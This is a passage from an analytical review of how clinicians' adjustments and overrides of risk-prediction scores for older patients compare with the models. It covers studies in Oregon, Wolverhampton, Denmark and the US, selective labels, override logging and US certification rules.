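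The adjustments may have removed useful distinctions between patients. The median score stayed at 2, but the upper quartile fell from 3 to 2, which suggests that clinicians lowered many of the higher scores. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that care that followed the scores could also have prevented some of the predicted events. In a companion analysis, *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians*, Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues (2022) found that patients whose scores a clinician had reviewed were more likely to enter care management, but the size of the adjustment made no difference. The review may have prompted the referral, or clinicians may have reviewed the patients they already meant to refer.

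The Oregon and Penn results differ less than they first appear to. Oregon's AUC gain for emergency visits in older patients was only 0.008, which a slightly different score or group of clinicians could easily turn into a loss. Penn did not test predictions of death, where Oregon's clinicians helped most. Bhatt, Majerczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Care Visit Cadence Based on Risk*, found a similar pattern at Oak Street Health, a primary care company for adults on Medicare. Machine learning predicted high costs and hospital admissions better than clinicians did, but it did not predict death better. That study compared models with clinicians' unaided judgement, so it supports the pattern only indirectly.

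### Adjusted scores against a standard score

*Primary care practices’ ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) compared practices that used different methods. Of 150 eligible practices in three states, the analysis included only six, all in Oregon. Four adjusted an algorithm's score, one used an algorithm alone and one relied on clinicians' intuition. Together they had scored 40,342 patients, with a mean age of 61. The researchers compared each practice's high-risk group with the patients ranked highest by Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC). Medicare uses HCC to adjust payments, and the version in this study used age, sex and diagnoses. The researchers set the HCC cut-offs to make the two groups about the same size.

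The paper reports that the two methods agreed on 38.6% of high-risk patients, or 2,613 of 6,771. It describes the 6,771 as everyone whom either method rated high-risk, but it also reports that 29,417 patients were high-risk by neither method, which leaves 10,925 who were high-risk by at least one. The 6,771 must therefore be roughly the size of each method's high-risk list. So about 39% of the patients on each list were also on the other, and only 24% of those on either list were on both. The paper's kappa of 0.26 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) is consistent with this reading.

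Dorr and colleagues could test which list was better only in the 3,381 patients with reliable outcome data, all of whom were on Medicare. Each cell below gives the sensitivity of the practices' own high-risk group, then the sensitivity of HCC in the same patients.

| Practices' method | Patients | Two or more emergency visits | Hospital admission | Costs of $30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
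| Adjusted algorithm (4 practices) | 2,088 | 40% / 37% | 36% / 44% | 37% / 46% |
| Intuition alone (1 practice) | 359 | 15% / 33% | 13% / 30% | 14% / 41% |
| Algorithm alone (1 practice) | 934 | 14% / 17% | 10% / 16% | 7% / 22% |

Clinicians' intuition alone identified fewer than half as many of the patients who went into hospital as HCC did. The study covered a single practice with 359 patients, but the gap was wide for all three outcomes.

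The evidence for adjustment is much weaker than the paper's conclusion that it "improved prediction". For admissions, the practices that adjusted their scores had a sensitivity of 36%, against 10% for the practice that used an algorithm alone. But HCC also did far better in the adjusting practices, 44% against 16%, so much of the difference comes from the patients or from how many of them each practice rated high-risk. According to the abstract, adjustment raised sensitivity by an average of 0.16. That figure comes from measuring each method against HCC and then comparing the adjusting practices with the one that used intuition. The same calculation against the practice that used an algorithm alone gives about 0.03, and for admissions the adjusting practices do slightly worse.

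The study also did not compare scores before and after adjustment in the same patients, so the practices that adjusted scores may have started with better algorithms. It also excluded anyone who died during the two-year observation period. This is a serious omission for older patients, because it removes many of the sickest people and leaves out death, the one outcome that clinicians seem to predict relatively well.

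The programmes the practices belonged to required them to provide care management for most of the patients they rated highest. If this care prevented admissions, it would have reduced the apparent accuracy of the practices' lists more than that of the HCC list.

### When GPs review only flagged patients

In Oregon, clinicians could raise the score of a patient whom the algorithm had rated low-risk. The Wolverhampton GPs could not, because they sorted only the patients whom the software had flagged. Parry and colleagues report how many patients in each group had an event (an A&E visit, emergency admission or death) within 30 days.

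| Group | Patients | Patients with an event | Event rate | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, so no GP review | 27,424 | 520 | 1.9% | 66% |
| Flagged, "No concern" | 3,450 | 182 | 5.3% | 23% |
| Flagged, "Concern" | 518 | 87 | 16.8% | 11% |

The GPs added information. If they had picked 518 flagged patients at random, about 35 would have had an event, but 87 of the patients they chose did. Their choices predicted deaths even better. The paper's mortality rates imply that about 25 of the 48 deaths among flagged patients were in the "Concern" group, which held 13% of those patients.

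The GPs removed 87% of the patients on the software's list, but only 68% of those who later had an event. Positive predictive value therefore rose from 6.7% for the software's list to 16.8% for the GPs' list. Sensitivity fell from 34% to 11%. This was unavoidable because the GPs could take patients off the list but could not add any, so every patient they removed who later had an event lowered it.

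The AUC for the whole population rose only from 0.610 to 0.614. We can infer little about the GPs from this, because they could change the order of only about 4% of the roughly 24 million pairs of patients behind the AUC, those in which the software had flagged both patients. Even if they had sorted the flagged patients perfectly, the AUC would have reached only about 0.63.

About two-thirds of the events happened to people no GP was asked to review, and over 90 days the share was 71%. The recently widowed man from the first section has a score well below the threshold, so his GP would not be asked to review him, though the GP might be worried about him. The share of events among unflagged patients would probably be lower in a service for older people only, because those in Wolverhampton had a mean age of 36 and most people in their eighties have something that would trigger a flag.

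Reviewing every patient would be very inefficient. The GPs reviewed about 15 flagged patients for each one who had an event, and they would have had to review about 53 unflagged patients to find one. Letting clinicians add patients they already worry about would take less work, although the study did not test this.

Parry and colleagues argue that GPs are most useful for ruling out events. The counts give this only weak support. Of all the flagged patients, 93.2% got through the month without an event, compared with 94.7% of those the GPs marked "No concern". (The paper prints 95.7%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The default entries for patients whom nobody reviewed in time may have hidden some of the GPs' skill. But a GP who stopped watching a patient because of a "No concern" rating would be relying on a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

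### What the reviews cost

Ricci and colleagues did not report how long the Oregon reviews took. If each took one minute, the 47,940 reviews would have taken about 800 hours. Clinicians changed only 14.3% of the scores, so that would be about seven minutes of review for each change. That might be a reasonable use of time if the changes led to better care, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

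*GP assessment of unmet need in a complex multimorbid population* (Parry, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports timings from Wolverhampton. GPs said that the quick review and a detailed assessment of needs together took 5 to 10 minutes for a patient they knew well, and up to 30 for a complex patient they knew less well. The paper estimates that a practice with 10,000 patients would initially have about 100 who need the detailed assessment. Reviewing and assessing those patients would take between 8 and 50 hours, on top of the time spent sorting through everyone else on the flagged list. The volunteers in the study managed to complete the detailed assessment for only 164 of the 516 adults they were concerned about.

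The detailed assessment also asked GPs whether a patient was likely to have an emergency admission within a month. Of the 118 patients for whom they thought this possible or probable, 20.3% went into hospital, against 19.6% of the other 46. This shows no sign that the GPs could predict admissions, although the admissions seem to have been counted over 90 days, not one month. For 125 of the 164 patients, the GPs also said they would not be surprised if the patient died within months. This group included 18 of the 20 patients who died within 90 days, compared with about 15 expected by chance, but with so few deaths the difference was not statistically significant.

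The value of a review also depends on who does it. The share of flagged patients marked "Concern" ranged from 2.5% in one practice to 27.6% in another. The researchers deliberately left the term undefined, and it could mean that a patient was unstable, had unmet needs or was in the last year of life. Differences between the practices' patients may explain some of the range, but an elevenfold gap suggests that the GPs also used different standards.

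In *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022) tested whether letting nursing staff adjust a score could reduce their work. An early warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, to help staff notice patients who are getting worse. The trial included 90,964 adult inpatients, not specifically older ones, at eight Danish hospitals, which alternated in random order between a standard score and an adjustable one. The adjustable version hardly reduced the work, as staff scored each patient 3.10 times a day instead of 3.14. Within 30 days, 4.6% of patients died with the adjustable score and 4.3% with the standard one. The difference was just within the margin that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable, but they advise caution with surgical patients, among whom mortality was higher with the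 adjustable score.

The best reason to ask clinicians to adjust older patients' scores is to find people who may be near the end of life, so that someone can talk to them about the care they want. The evidence for this is suggestive but fairly consistent. For predicting hospital admissions, a better algorithm may be an easier way to improve the list. In the four Oregon practices that adjusted their scores, HCC identified more of the patients who went into hospital, without taking any of the clinicians' time.

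## Why do a model and a clinician disagree?

A model and a clinician can disagree about a patient for at least six reasons, and several do not require changing the model's predictions. If a diagnosis code is out of date, someone needs to correct the record. If the GP has misjudged the patient, someone needs to tell the GP. If the GP accepts the score but has nowhere to refer the patient, a model that treated the missing referral as a correction would wrongly learn that the score was too high.

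### What can lie behind a disagreement

Sometimes the clinician knows something that is not in the record. For example, an 83-year-old man with diabetes might have a low risk score but rely on his wife to give him his insulin. If she has just gone into hospital, his GP may think that he will need admission within the week.

In other cases the record is wrong or late. Mrs Harding's long-healed ulcer raised her frailty score. If a hospital letter about new heart failure took ten days to arrive, her score would be too low until then. Medication lists are often unreliable too. *A Prediction Model to Identify Clinically Relevant Medication Discrepancies* found at least one clinically relevant discrepancy for 287 of 824 emergency department patients (35%). A score that counts medicines, as the eFI does, will include some of these errors.

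The outcome label can also be wrong. Suppose a model predicts that an 88-year-old woman will fall, and her GP doubts it. She trips on a rug and breaks her wrist, but the hospital codes only the fracture. Anyone who checks the prediction against the hospital's data will count the model as wrong and the GP as right.

Clinicians also make mistakes. A GP may picture a 79-year-old man as he was last summer, still digging his allotment, and overlook two hospital admissions since then that raised his score. Tiredness, prejudice or a memorable recent case can also distort a clinician's estimate.

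A clinician may also agree with a score but be unable to act on it. For example, a GP may agree that a woman of 86 has a high risk of falling but not refer her because the local falls clinic has closed its waiting list. An Australian trial, *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, shows how hard it can be to distinguish this from disagreement. Hospital teams received alerts about patients who might be near the end of life (4,268 patients, median age 84), but intensive care admissions did not decrease. The doctors may have disagreed with the alerts, agreed but been unable to change the patients' care, or never planned intensive care for most of these patients.

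### Risk, need and likely benefit

A model and a clinician may also disagree because the model estimates a patient's risk of admission, while the clinician judges whether a care manager would help. For example, a 90-year-old man with end-stage heart failure has a very high risk of admission, but his GP does not put him forward for a care manager because a hospice nurse already visits every day and a care manager would probably add little. Doctors at the American clinics described in *Implementation of an Interdisciplinary, Team-Based Complex Care Support Health Care Model* could turn down frequent hospital users because their needs were already being met, or because they were declining too fast to benefit.

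In *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction*, Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013) compared the patients GPs chose with those an insurer's software chose. In autumn 2009, 14 GPs in south-west Germany picked candidates from lists of their patients for a planned programme to prevent avoidable admissions. Separately, the software picked eligible patients in the top tenth for predicted risk of admission. The GPs alone chose 203 patients, the software alone chose 281, and 30 were on both lists.

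The patients the software selected were older (median age 78, against 70) and much sicker than those the GPs selected. In the following year, 49% of the software's selections went into hospital, compared with 26% of the GPs', and 10% died, compared with 2%. The programme had not yet started, so it could not have changed these figures. The GPs' list was clearly worse at predicting risk. But the GPs were choosing people for the programme, and earlier interviews suggested that they chose patients who were willing and able to take part.

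Freund and colleagues go further and suggest that the GPs foresaw which patients would get worse, because admissions rose among the patients they chose. The yearly figures don't really support this, because most of the rise came before the GPs made their choice. The share of these patients with an admission rose from 16% in 2007 to 27% in 2009, and was 26% in 2010. The GPs may have noticed a recent decline. The study also didn't test whether the patients they chose would have benefited more, since nobody had yet received the programme.

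Treating the highest-risk patients first makes some sense if a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it cuts risk by a quarter, someone at 40% gains 10 percentage points and someone at 8% gains two. But the treatment may not work equally well in everyone. *Applications and implicit assumptions in dementia risk scores* reviews LIBRA, a dementia score that many papers propose using to choose people for prevention. Two trials of prevention programmes, PreDIVA and FINGER, found no sign that the effect depended on the LIBRA score. *The High-benefit Approach* proposes selecting people by their estimated gain from treatment instead, and tests this on data from a large randomised trial of blood-pressure control. Few services for frail older people are likely to have a trial large enough to estimate those gains.

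### Finding the cause

A service cannot investigate every disagreement, but it can review a sample. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Look up the data that went into the score on the day, and check whether they were correct and complete.
2. Ask the clinician what they were judging (risk, need or benefit), what else they knew, and whether anything stopped them from acting.
3. Give the full notes to another clinician who has seen neither the score nor the first clinician's opinion.
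4. Check the recorded outcome against the notes.
5. Pool the cases that are still unexplained, and compare outcomes across many similar patients.

The last step is necessary because two people can interpret the same correct facts differently, and one patient's outcome will rarely show whose interpretation was better.

Eguale, Bastardot and colleagues (2024) carried out a review of this kind in *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk*. The software, from the company MedAware, sorts patients who take opioid painkillers into three levels of risk for opioid use disorder. The researchers drew 60 patients from each level, and 22% of the patients were 65 or over. Two clinicians read each patient's record without seeing the software's result, then agreed on a level.

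The software's level differed from the clinicians' in 54 of the 180 cases. Three researchers looked for the reasons and usually found more than one per case. In 39 cases (72%), the clinicians and the software had the same medication data but weighed them differently. In 30 cases (56%), the clinicians had used facts that appeared only in the written notes. Software bugs, such as wrong dosage units, contributed to 10 cases (19%).

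The direction of the disagreement helped indicate its cause. Missing notes contributed to 27 of the 41 cases where the software's level was lower than the clinicians', but only three of the 13 where it was higher. Bugs affected five cases in each group, a much larger share of the 13.

The most common reason for disagreement, a different interpretation of the same data, does not show who was right. The study used the clinicians' agreed level as the standard and did not follow the patients to see who developed a disorder. Before they conferred, the two clinicians had chosen the same level for only 126 of the 180 patients. The software also matched their agreed level for 126 patients, so it disagreed with them as often as they had first disagreed with each other.

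### A false alarm that was a missed diagnosis

A wrong outcome label can make a correct flag look like an error. *Detection of emergency department patients at risk of dementia through artificial intelligence* (Cohen, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a dementia algorithm built at Yale from 759,665 emergency visits by people aged 65 and over. For training, patients were labelled as having dementia if their records contained at least two earlier dementia codes. Geriatricians and geriatric psychiatrists then reviewed the charts of 400 randomly chosen patients, 29 of whom had too little data to judge.

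| Experts' judgement | Dementia codes | Patients | Flagged by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Yes | 38 | 30 |
| Dementia | No | 49 | 8 |
| No dementia | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| No dementia | No | 280 | 5 |
| Total | | 371 | 45 |

Thirteen of the 45 flags were false alarms according to the diagnosis codes, but the experts found probable dementia in eight of those 13 patients, about 18% of everyone flagged (the abstract gives 17%). If an emergency doctor had dismissed these eight flags because the patients had no diagnosis, all eight dismissals would have been recorded as correct overrides.

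Agreement between the algorithm and the experts was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. The algorithm was much better at finding people whom doctors had already diagnosed. It flagged 30 of the 38 patients with known dementia but missed 41 of the 49 whose dementia was undiagnosed. This is unsurprising, because its most useful inputs included prescriptions for dementia drugs and visits to geriatric specialists, which patients whose memory nobody has checked will not have.

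The codes had missed 49 of the 87 patients whom the experts thought had dementia, so a model that reproduced the codes perfectly would have missed them too. Cohen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a training method that treats the dementia status of patients without codes as unknown, instead of assuming they are healthy. The experts read charts but did not examine anyone, so they too would have missed any dementia that was not reflected in the notes.

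### Five types of override

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose sorting clinicians' overrides by what each one should change. They work for Altitude, which recommends treatments for people with long-term conditions, so their scheme covers treatment recommendations rather than risk scores. In one example, the software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions, for a 67-year-old with heart failure.

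| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that is not in the data | The patient says she has stopped taking her tablets | The information available to the model |
| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The model's ranking of the options |
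| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing in the model; leave the override out of its training data |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | A cardiologist has to approve the drug | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug, and refers the patient | Support for the clinician |

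Only one of the five types of disagreement is a direct reason to change what the model recommends. If 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good drug because they have never prescribed it, a model that treats every override as evidence against the drug will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues also describe a training method meant to prevent this, but they have not yet published any results.

The scheme has no separate type for a clinician who is wrong. Capability covers a nurse who is unsure how to start a drug, but not a confident doctor who misjudges the patient. That doctor's override would probably count as judgement, and would shift the model towards the doctor's error. A wrong outcome label does not fit any of the types either.

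Clinicians do not label their overrides in this way, so software has to infer the type, partly from what the clinician did instead. A different dose of the same drug suggests context or judgement, while a referral elsewhere suggests protocol or capability. A clinician who rejects every recommendation about heart failure may lack confidence in that field, whereas a single rejection is more likely to be about the patient. The software can also compare the decision with those of colleagues and use any reason the clinician ticked on the screen. Singh and colleagues recommend giving each override a probability for each type, because many will not fit neatly into one.

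Comparison with colleagues is the least convincing of these clues. If 85% of the most capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one GP rejects, the scheme treats the rejection as a sign that the GP is probably less capable. But the GP may know something about this patient that would have changed the others' minds. The method also estimates capability partly from how well the current model predicts a clinician's decisions, so a good clinician who often disagrees with a poor model could be rated incapable. The paper acknowledges this circularity and proposes checking the trained model against patient outcomes.

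A clinician may seem to disagree with a model when they are only following local rules. Korup, Almarsdóttir and Magnussen (2023), in *Comparison of prioritisation algorithms for the selection of patients for medication reviews*, watched six pharmacists choose patients in a Danish emergency department that admitted adults of all ages. One risk score, MERIS, rated 146 of the 230 patients they chose as low-risk. The pharmacists' choices should not be treated as judgements of risk, because the department told them to favour patients who had stayed longest and those whose medicines were not yet in the electronic record, and they themselves rated 106 of the 230 reviews "not important".

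### Do clinicians add information?

Even when clinicians know things that the model does not, they may not use them well. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether clinicians' predictions contain useful information beyond the model's inputs. It works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs to the model are identical, or as close as possible.
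2. Count how many of the clinicians' predictions for these patients were wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions, so that each patient gets the one made for the other.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two 82-year-old women have identical inputs to the model. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends the other home, where she does well. Swapping the decisions turns two correct predictions into two errors. If the doctor had no useful information beyond the inputs, a swap would be just as likely to remove errors as to add them. The test therefore starts by assuming that the doctor's prediction and the outcome are independent given the inputs. If almost none of the sets of predictions produced by such swaps do as well as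 the real one, that assumption is probably false.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

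The score was slightly more accurate than the doctors. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, catching 99% of those with a bad outcome and correctly sending home 24% of the rest. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have admitted 80%, caught 98% of those with a bad outcome and correctly sent home 33% of the rest. Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Of 1,808 pairs, swapping the decisions would have increased the errors in 66 and reduced them in only four. Some of these pairs were not exact matches, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, which were all exact matches, swapping would have increased the errors in 42 and reduced them in two. Probably none of the 1,000 shuffles matched the doctors' real record by luck (p < 0.001).

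So clinicians can be less accurate than a score overall and still have information that would improve it. The result does not show how much that information would improve the score, that clinicians should overrule the score, or that any particular override was right. In the other 1,738 pairs, a swap made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

A model might be able to use the same information as the doctors, and the test does not rule this out. Alur and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out, and the score also ignores age. A model that included both might capture much of what the doctors added. Similarly, Oregon's clinicians may have improved a score partly by considering age and medicines.

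The test becomes harder to use when a model has dozens of inputs, because few patients will match on all of them. A service could instead pair patients with the same risk score and check whether clinicians' opinions add anything to the score. It would still need to know the patients' outcomes, which can depend on the clinicians' decisions. In the bleeding study, for example, patients could have an urgent procedure only in hospital, so being admitted may have caused some of the outcomes that admission was supposed to predict. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem was small because a different specialist decided on procedures and the researchers could see which patients came back after going home.

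### Outcomes that depend on the clinician's decision

Clinicians do not choose at random which patients to test or treat, and outcomes are available only for the patients they choose. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If a doctor decides against a heart scan for an 85-year-old woman whom the model has flagged, nobody will find out what the scan would have shown. The result is therefore often missing for the overrides that could be most useful for improving the model.

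Missing results can bias the model as well as shrink the dataset. In the invented figures below, an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) is the model's only input, and an invasive test is the only way to find a blocked artery. Doctors give the invasive test to most people with an abnormal ECG, but to people with a normal ECG mainly when their symptoms are alarming.

| ECG | Patients | Tested | Blockage among the tested | Blockage among the untested |
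|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 95 | 45 (47%) | 5 of 905 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 900 | 315 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk than an abnormal one. That is accurate for those patients, but the opposite is true for untested patients, so its predictions for them would be dangerously wrong.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real emergency patients, though not specifically older ones. They trained three ECG models on patients who had the invasive test. In that group, the models predicted who would get a stent or bypass with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. In untested patients, the same models predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Some drop was likely because the outcomes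 differ, but that difference alone would not normally reverse a ranking. Models trained elsewhere to detect heart attacks kept AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 in the untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31.

Statisticians often try to correct for selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, this worked when the weights used both the model's inputs and the clinical information that had led doctors to order the test, but not when they used the inputs alone. That is a good reason to record why a clinician ordered a test or decided against one.

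Age can make the problem worse. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) includes a simulation in which older patients have a higher risk but fewer recorded outcomes, so a model's accuracy is measured mostly on younger, healthier people. The simulation assumes this pattern, so it does not show how often doctors leave older patients untested.

Treatment decisions can also make the recorded outcome differ from the one a model is meant to predict. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 adults who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors withdraw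 life support. The same problem could arise when an 88-year-old man dies after his doctors decide against intensive care.

For each of these patients, at least three experts estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers compared models trained with and without these estimates. Two of the models, one of each kind, ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the patients with unknown outcomes, the model trained without the estimates differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, and the model trained with them by five. But the model trained with the estimates gave much less accurate probabilities for the patients with known outcomes. The estimates are also only opinions, and they may reflect the same pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment.

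## How are overrides recorded, and what do the records miss?

Developers can learn from an override only if they can later find out what the clinician saw and decided, and why. Ordinary alert software may store little more than the fact that an alert opened and someone closed it.

Singh and colleagues, who proposed the five override types, would record seven things for each decision: the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the setting and the patient's later outcome. The setting includes how the clinic is paid, because a doctor paid per visit has a reason to refer a patient that a doctor paid for results does not. The record for a risk score needs a few more fields, including the model version and the clinician's own estimate of the risk.

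### A filled-in record

In this invented example, Mrs Harding's practice uses a model that predicts emergency admission within a year and flags anyone with a risk of 30% or more.

| Field | Entry | Why retraining needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | Saved copy of the model's inputs at 09:40, including a fall in February and old codes for dizziness and a stomach ulcer | Staff may correct the record later |
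| Model version | 2.3 | Another version might give her a different score |
| Score and threshold shown | 40%, flagged at 30% | The GP may dispute the number, the flag or both |
| Seen? | Opened at 10:12 | Nobody can disagree with a score they never saw |
| Clinician's own estimate | 20%, entered before the score appeared | It is independent of the model |
| Action | Flag rejected, no care manager, medication review booked | The GP rejected the flag but still acted on some of the risk |
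| Reason | From the menu: "Record out of date". Comment: "Dizziness and ulcer resolved years ago. Tripped on a rug, now gone. Cooks and bathes without help." | It shows whether to correct the data, the model or neither |
| Role | GP, has known her for nine years | A nurse who met her today would know different things |
| Time | 12 March 2025, 10:14 | The follow-up year starts here |
| Care that followed | Review on 19 March, one sedating tablet stopped | The care may have changed the outcome |
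| Outcome | Alive, no emergency admission by 12 March 2026 | It allows a comparison of both estimates with real events across many patients |

The saved copy of the inputs matters most when the record was wrong. Suppose the GP deletes the two old codes at 10:15. If developers rebuild the inputs from the record a year later, they will find a patient with no dizziness and no ulcer, and a score of 40% that they cannot reproduce. They may conclude that the GP corrected a bad prediction, when the GP had corrected bad data.

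Clinicians need to record their own estimate before they see the score, because a GP who would otherwise have written 20% might write 30% after seeing a score of 40%. A numerical estimate is also more informative than a yes or no on whether they agree with the score. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a clinician who changes a treatment recommendation gives more information than one who only rejects it, because the change shows what the clinician preferred.

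A precise time helps developers count deaths soon after a review, which the Oregon study could miss. It is easy to forget to record the care that followed, but without that entry, Mrs Harding's year at home might seem to support the GP's estimate of 20%.

Software can fill in most of these fields. Only the estimate and the reason take the GP's time, and a practice could ask for them in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten. The sample would also include cases where the GP and the model agree. If the practice asked only about rejected flags, it would learn nothing about how carefully GPs had accepted the others.

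The clinician's identity is a sensitive field. Developers need it to find out whether some clinicians predict better than others, but a manager could use it to single out those who override most often.

### What ordinary logs leave out

Suppose a model flags 1,000 older patients in a year, and the alert appears on a GP's screen for 600 of them. The GPs reject 90 flags, confirm 150 and close the other 360 alerts without answering. The override rate is 9% of all flags, 15% of those displayed or 38% of those answered. A developer who has only the list of rejections can calculate just the first figure, and may treat the other 910 flags as correct.

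Some of the 360 closed windows are disagreements that the GP didn't record. In other cases, the GP may have agreed but had no time to act, or may have closed the window without reading it. The log contains the same entry for all 360.

Confirmed flags can mislead too. Singh and colleagues describe an imaginary clinician early in her career who accepts 95% of recommendations. Her acceptance of any one recommendation is nearly uninformative, because she would probably have accepted it whatever it was. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, though, since the model may be good. Recording clinicians' estimates before they see the score would help to distinguish the two. If a clinician's estimates are often 20 points away from the model's and she accepts the score anyway, she is probably deferring to it.

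"Accepted" and "rejected" are also crude categories for how clinicians respond to advice. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians responded to AI advice on sepsis by ignoring it, relying on it, considering it or negotiating with it. A log with only two options doesn't show whether a clinician ignored the advice or considered it before rejecting it.

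Default entries are worse than missing entries because they look like decisions. If a model were trained on the 492 default "No concern" entries from Wolverhampton, each would count as a case where a GP had examined the patient and rejected the flag. Where the score stands unless someone changes it, patients whom nobody reviewed are instead counted as cases where the clinician agreed with the score. A separate value for "not reviewed" would fix both errors.

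Logs of responses to alerts also omit patients who never triggered one, such as the recently widowed man. To record his GP's worry, the software would need a button that lets clinicians add a patient.

### Reasons from a menu and reasons in free text

Much of the research on override reasons concerns drug alerts for patients of all ages. Wright, McEvoy, Aaron and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the menus that ten American sites offered to clinicians who dismissed a warning that two drugs might interact. The sites used 177 different reasons in total, with 3 to 100 on each menu. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed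 the risk.

These answers are hard to use for retraining. "Will monitor" only records a plan, so a developer would have to check the record to find out whether anyone did the monitoring. A doctor may choose "benefit outweighs risk" after weighing up the patient's case, or because the option was near the top and the doctor needed to close the window. If users can't close an alert without picking a reason, every override in the log will have one, but some will be meaningless. An option such as "no time to answer" would at least allow an honest response.

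Free text takes longer to analyse, but it can reveal faults that menu options don't cover. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) looked for broken alerts by reading samples of clinicians' comments at a Boston health system. They covered every alert rule with at least ten comments, and judged 62 of the 120 rules to be broken and another 13 to need improvement. They then tested whether software could find the broken rules. Ranking the rules by number of comments did worse than chance, with only 8 of the top 20 broken. Ranking them by how often the comments contained irritated words put 16 broken rules in the top 20, and a simple machine-learning classifier put 17 there.

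So the tone of the complaints was a much better guide than their number. However, the method depends on clinicians writing comments, and it cannot find a faulty rule that everyone dismisses without comment. It also suits alerts better than risk scores, because a drug alert that fires for the wrong patient is often visibly wrong and a doctor can say so briefly, whereas a risk of 40% that should be 25% looks reasonable on the screen.

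### Why the override rate for drug alerts does not transfer

Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. This historical range is a poor guide to how often clinicians disagree with risk scores, although it is often used as evidence that they ignore decision support.

One reason is that a drug alert interrupts a doctor to prompt reconsideration of a decision to prescribe, while a risk score usually gives an estimate before anyone has decided what to do. The alert may fire again each time the doctor renews the prescription, so one disagreement can produce a dozen overrides. With a risk score, a clinician can accept the estimate but decline the care that goes with it.

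The override rate also depends on which patients are counted, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing who was eligible for review. The Wolverhampton GPs' list had "No concern" against 87% of flagged patients, which is within the range of override rates for drug alerts. But the software had assessed everyone in the six practices, and the same entries cover only 11% of them. In Oregon, clinicians reviewed scores at every level of risk and changed 14%.

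Even for drug alerts, the override rate does not show whether clinicians were right. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of recommendations about prescribing for patients with reduced kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Kidney function declines with age, so the kidney alerts are especially relevant to older patients. A model that learned equally from both sets of overrides would pick up useful corrections to the allergy alerts, but it would also learn doctors' mistakes about kidney prescribing, which could endanger patients.

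### What American and European rules require

In the United States, a federal certification rule covers some of this data. Developers who want government certification for health-record software must meet a set of criteria, and the one for decision support is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). *Decision support interventions* (2024), the government's guide to the criterion, sets out the text. The software must let users give electronic feedback on certain interventions and let a limited group of staff export it in a form that computers can process. The export must include at least:

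- the intervention
- the action taken
- any feedback from the user
- the user
- the date
- the location

Unlike Mrs Harding's record, this minimum omits the patient's identity and state, the score, the threshold, the model version, the clinician's own estimate and the outcome. A hospital might be able to link the export to its other records, but the rule does not require that. The rule covers what software must be able to do, so it does not oblige clinicians to give feedback or hospitals to read it.

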